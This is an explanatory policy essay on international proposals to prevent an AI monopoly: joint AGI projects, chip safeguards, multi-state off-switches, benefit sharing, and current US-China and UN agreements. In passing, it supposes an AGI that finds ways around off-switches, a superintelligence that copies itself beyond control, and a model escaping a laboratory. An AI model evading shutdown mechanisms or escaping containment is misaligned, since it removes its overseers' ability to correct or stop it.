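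Under this proposal, a country could earn access to chips by accepting safeguards, a bargain that American chip controls now lack. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a similar proposal under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Belfield expects complaints that the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, divides the world unfairly, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers who might resent it. The agreement would also reward smuggling and efforts to do without advanced chips.

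The plan depends on compute remaining essential to the best models, and it would be slow. The nuclear agency adopted its model agreement on inspections thirteen years after it was founded. More fundamentally, the proposed agency would check whether projects were safe and secure, but not who owned them, so an American company could pass every inspection and still end up with the only AGI. Belfield partly addresses this by also proposing a joint project, similar to Forethought's, between the United States, its allies and private companies.

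### Computers that several states can shut down

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), published in 2026, proposes an international organisation based on the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few remote sites, supervise AI development there, and monitor how people used the results. Its executive would be as independent as the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community. As the danger receded, states would get back more of the computing power, under quotas that took account of population and need.

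The proposed organisation is distinctive in how easily its members could stop its work. A minority, perhaps 30%, could switch off computers anywhere in the system. If someone took control of the organisation, a state with missiles could destroy its sites, which would be far from cities to limit deaths.

A low threshold protects small states, since even a large coalition could not shield a dangerous project. With ten members, though, any three could turn off AI that the other seven relied on, and they might demand concessions for leaving it on. The missiles would bring back the risk of war between nuclear powers. Under the strategy, European states would begin the process, partly by warning that they might act against AI projects outside a cooperative framework. Its author is not certain that the approach would do more good than harm.

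| | Who builds | Who decides | Who benefits | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelsat for AGI** | Companies under contract | The United States alone on ordinary matters, and two-thirds of votes on major ones | Shareholders, with 10% for countries in good standing | Founders with off-switches, number unspecified |
| **MAGIC** | One laboratory | Not specified | All members | The laboratory, if it cannot prove a model safe |
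| **International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement** | Companies, under national regulation | National governments, using shared standards | Developers and their customers, with help for other countries | National regulators, and exporters who withhold new chips |
| **MSADS** | Developers at supervised sites | An independent executive, with checks by member states | Members, through quotas and shared technology | About 30% of members, or one state by force |

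### A monopoly with several owners

All of these designs except Belfield's inspectorate would prevent one kind of AI monopoly by creating another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a joint project could come to rule everyone. Its board would decide whom the first AGI obeyed. If that AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could automate the economy, build an army, disarm other states and prevent anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force the board to give power back, though it might choose to.

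Several governments on the board could check one another, but outsiders would be worse off. A single country that built AGI would face rivals able to threaten war or cut off its chip supplies. A coalition would have more military power, could include the whole chip industry, and would leave fewer strong countries outside to restrain it.

Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to a body representing everyone. One of its arguments is that replacing one ruler with a hundred million people who have a say multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a much weaker one for leaving people out. The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population, and the rest would live under a world government they had no part in choosing.

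It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The survey does not show how these countries' governments would vote on AI.

Forethought is divided about central control. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The Intelsat plan's author has also become more hesitant since writing it, and now thinks that an intelligence explosion driven by software is more likely to be modest and that ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to make AI do what people intend.

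### A treaty without China

China is the state most likely to treat a joint Western project as a hostile monopoly. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group, assuming the United States would refuse to include it. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of spying. By contrast, the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto each.

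Forethought's proposal may not offer China enough to stop it racing. If China bought every share on sale and received its portion of the reserved 10%, it would own about 24% of the project. In the example from Tan's model, neither side gained by rushing only if the loser of the race received at least 44% of the prize. The comparison is rough because Tan's model has only two players. But China would also have to pay for nearly all of its 24% and give up its own frontier training.

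The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a treaty, led jointly by the United States and China, that would prevent superintelligence and serious misuse and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. Guerreschi, who convened the coalition in 2024, argues that neither President Trump nor President Xi would accept a treaty led by someone else. The coalition has ten member organisations and has raised about $60,000 from its main funder. It has focused on persuading people who might influence Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon.

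An American-Chinese version would need an early agreement on when each country hands over its chips and who can switch them off in the meantime, to avoid the kind of dispute over which steps come first that divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

### Whether the safeguards would survive AGI

Voting rules would be the first safeguard to fail, because they work only while members need each other's money, chips and researchers, and a government with AGI might soon need none of these. Forethought proposes that members replace the interim agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's other members renegotiated successfully because they could threaten to take their traffic elsewhere, but after AGI, bargaining power could move towards whoever controlled the data centres.

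Withholding chips would work slowly, if at all. Off-switches could work at once, but only if the other members noticed the betrayal in time, were willing to lose their own AI services, and trusted that the switches still worked. A government planning to break away could ask its AGI to find a way around the switches, which is a reason to build them from simple parts and put them under foreign guard.

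With those precautions, the switches could probably stop a sudden seizure by a government whose AI was only a little better than everyone else's, but probably not a superintelligence that had already copied itself elsewhere or found a way to disarm the other members. The safeguards are therefore most dependable if AI advances slowly, which is also when a monopoly would be easiest to undo.

### Promises to share the benefits

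Under every design, some states would give up a chance to build AGI in return for a share of what it produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leader in AI could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and money.

The benefits that the leader could share differ in how easily it could take them back. It can cut off access to a model overnight. The recipient keeps any chips, though they lose value as better ones appear, and the leader cannot recover money once it is spent. A copy of the model's weights is the hardest benefit to withdraw and also the most dangerous to share, because the recipient could misuse it or have it stolen. Sharing technology can also encourage a race, since a state that has nearly caught up has more reason to try to win.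 Money is less likely to do this, though a state could spend it on chips.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. Under a "windfall clause", an AI developer would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI similarly capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

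Governments also have a poor record of sharing wealth. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. They also warn that if a country came to rely on shared AI and the leader then withdrew it, the country would be worse off than if it had never had access. The leader could use the threat of withdrawal to dictate the country's policy, they add.

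Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Benefits include cheap access to a model, while power includes holding the model's weights or a veto over its deployment. Justen thinks a state may demand a share of power before it gives up its own AI programme. A leader in AI can make either kind of promise more believable by keeping smaller promises first, agreeing in advance on penalties, or giving a neutral party something valuable to hold, which the leader forfeits if it cheats. Justen admits that these measures may stop working once the leader has a decisive advantage.

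Outsiders would therefore do better to insist on things they can hold before AGI exists, such as data centres on their own territory and a piece of the key. The 10% that Forethought reserves for countries in good standing does not qualify, because members could take the shares away and would decide by vote which countries were in good standing.

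## What governments have agreed on AI so far

As of 5 December 2026, no government had signed anything like these draft treaties, and no agreement between states limited how capable an AI system may be or who may own AGI. Governments had agreed on a human rights convention, two United Nations bodies and a series of declarations. The United States and China had also agreed to warn each other about serious accidents.

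| | Force | Who is in | Bearing on an AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention (2024)** | Binds states that ratify it | Signatories include the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | Protects democratic institutions from misuse of AI, but exempts national security |
| **UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025)** | No power over states | Dialogue open to every UN member | Give countries without advanced AI evidence and a voice |
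| **World AI Cooperation Organization (2025)** | Chinese proposal | Open to other states | Meant to stop a few countries and companies keeping AI to themselves |
| **US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026)** | Political promise | Two governments | None |
| **Paris Call (2026)** | Declaration | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, by France's count | France wants companies to accept it before they can sell in a market |
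| **Bridgetown Call (November 2026)** | Declaration | Issued by a summit in Barbados | Asks for investment in poorer countries' AI |

### A convention with a large exemption

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

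States that ratify must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy, and give people a way to complain if it harms them. Article 5 comes closest to addressing the fear of a monopoly. It requires each state to try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine its democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of the courts. That would cover the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

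But Article 3 lets a state exempt whatever it does to protect its national security, and excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A president's military AI and a company's unreleased superintelligence could therefore both fall outside the rules.

The European Union's AI Act has more force, because it is already law in 27 countries. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and offers it in the EU must normally test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The act doesn't limit the number of developers or how far one may get ahead of the others, and it too exempts military uses.

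### What the United Nations has set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The Dialogue lets governments, companies and researchers discuss what to do. Neither body covers military AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or require a developer to reveal unpublished results. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

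Even so, these bodies bring new countries into discussions on AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue in July had never taken part in one before, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). Independent evidence from the panel could also help governments judge a leader's claims. In 1946 secrecy kept others from correcting General Groves's estimate of the American lead. The panel can make such mistakes less likely only where developers publish enough for it to work with.

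In its latest brief, released on 22 November, the panel says that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommends that countries test the models in their own languages.

### The call from Bridgetown

The next day Barbados and the United Nations held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Guterres warned that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He said that power, which had once moved from one country to another, was now moving from states to a small number of companies and people. He also complained that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies.

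Guterres asked governments to start work on a framework for managing AI risks, with common testing methods, basic transparency rules, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply these measures alone. He wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading. The Law of the Sea Convention took fifteen years from first proposal to final text, but a framework without binding duties could be much quicker.

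His proposal would make powerful AI safer and more open to scrutiny, but it would not stop a single company or state from monopolizing it. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, instead urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the ability of poorer countries to build and use AI. Participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips shared by several countries. Such a pool would probably be large enough to run and adapt existing models, but far too small to train a rival to the best ones.

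Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and thought this should be a condition of buying them. The switch would protect Barbados from an AI agent that attacked one of its banks, but not from the company cutting off Barbados, which is the danger for a country that depends on a monopolist.

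### The Paris Call and earlier declarations

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, allAfrica reports. He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a country's market. That requirement would give a voluntary declaration some force. Countries without a leading AI company still have customers, much as countries without a radio industry had coastlines that Marconi wanted. A few small markets could not put much pressure on a developer, but the whole European Union could. The pressure would weaken if a company with AGI no longer needed foreign customers.

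Earlier summits produced similar declarations. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was about catastrophic risks. The statement from a Paris summit in February 2025 went further on monopoly and listed "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. It supports wider access to AI on a voluntary basis, so the United States could endorse it without giving anything up.

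### China's case against a few holders

China has made the most direct official argument against an AI monopoly. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in the same city, to promote joint research, help poorer countries use AI and coordinate rules. President Xi Jinping made a similar case in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

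The argument suits China, which trails the United States and cannot legally buy the best American chips, so it would gain if other countries came to see American restrictions as hoarding. China can also offer them open-weight models, which anyone can copy and keep. But Li's proposal would not give other members a vote over what Chinese developers build, or a share in it. If the organisation's members adopted Chinese models and standards, they might come to depend on China instead of the United States. The Soviet Union took a comparable position in 1982, when it attacked monopoly over the seabed partly because it expected American companies to get there first.

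### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts agree in substance that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

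The US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its announcement.

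The incident channel is less complete than some people's comparisons to the Cold War hotline suggest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

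The Cold War precedent suggests that the missing rules could take years. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, under a memorandum that specified its cables and teleprinters. They did not promise until 1971 to notify each other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

Chinese negotiators seem to understand the gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, says the two sides could use the November talks to first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if one side failed to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiating team told 玉渊谭天 that there had been too little time for such details in September.

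As it stands, the channel is for accidents. A government would use it if a model escaped from a laboratory, but would have no duty to use it when its own developers were about to build superintelligence. Wagman's proposal would come closer to covering both cases, because governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or an unusual jump in the use of chips, and slow down when those signs appeared. The same signs also indicate that a leader is pulling away. A leader that reported them would be telling its rival when to speed up or attack, so it would probably want limits on both sides before it agreed to report anything.

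### What one side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Most of what they reportedly agreed about AI comes from statements American officials made afterwards.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** (September) | In writing | In writing |
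| **Incident channel** (September) | In writing | In writing |
| **Some joint "guardrails" for AI** (November) | Trump, in remarks | No specific mechanism described |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** (November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television | Xi's general call to keep AI under human control |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on the guardrails but did not go into how to define superintelligence. According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry said that Xi asked for coordination against AI risks and Trump asked for cooperation, but its account did not describe any agreed safety mechanism.

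Bessent gave the more specific account the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the same interview he described it as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second might apply only to the order that starts a war.

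Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrower, but both governments included it in their written accounts, so each can quote the other's words.

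Even a clear rule on human involvement would do little to prevent an AI monopoly. It would prevent a machine from starting a war by itself, but a leader whose generals approved every AI plan could still use AI to defeat everyone else. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. At the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or stifle AI. The United States also tightened the chip controls that week.

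### Whether the dialogue has met

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but it was the first only under the Trump administration, since Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. The pre-summit talks also explain why both governments called the November session the "next" one, although they had only just created the dialogue.

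It is doubtful that the November session took place. On 8 October, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to "advance" the dialogue and the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

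The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and no separate session seems to have been announced by 5 December. Officials therefore appear to have met once, before the dialogue formally existed. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

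### Two different conversations

The two states leading in AI talk to each other about accidents and weapons because they can agree on those subjects while still trying to win. Neither gains if a model escapes or a machine starts a war, but the leader would lose something by limiting the race itself. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same article that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI for global competition makes it very hard to take aggressive action together.

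States that are far behind ask for chips, training, tests in their own languages and a part in the negotiations. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that most states had had little say in technologies that would shape their futures, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These countries seldom ask for a cap on what the leaders build. They want AI's benefits soon, and many fear going without AI more than they fear someone else having too much of it. China speaks at the United Nations for countries that a monopoly would exclude, but it negotiates with the United States as one of the two powers that might hold one.

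The governments with the most reason to fear an AI monopoly are mostly bargaining for money and access, which a leader in AI can grant without giving up control. European governments got votes in Intelsat by demanding them as a group. No comparable group has yet made its cooperation conditional on a share of control over AGI.

### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

If governments are slow, the few companies that lead in AI might make their own pact. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier" inside each company, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was slowing down and competitive pressure did not justify recklessness.

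American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. A pact to delay new models could therefore be illegal, even if the companies made it for safety reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, it led to unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 carmakers settled a government case accusing them of agreeing to hold back devices that reduced pollution.

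The law is strict for good reason. A pact among the leading AI companies could keep smaller rivals out and make the leaders' position permanent, which would bring a shared monopoly closer. But the law also makes it harder for the leaders to stop a race that might leave one of them in sole control.

The companies could instead lobby together for regulation, which American law allows competitors to do. If Congress then imposed the same limit on every developer, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. A law could also cover companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. It could not bind developers in China, so Washington would need a treaty to restrain them.
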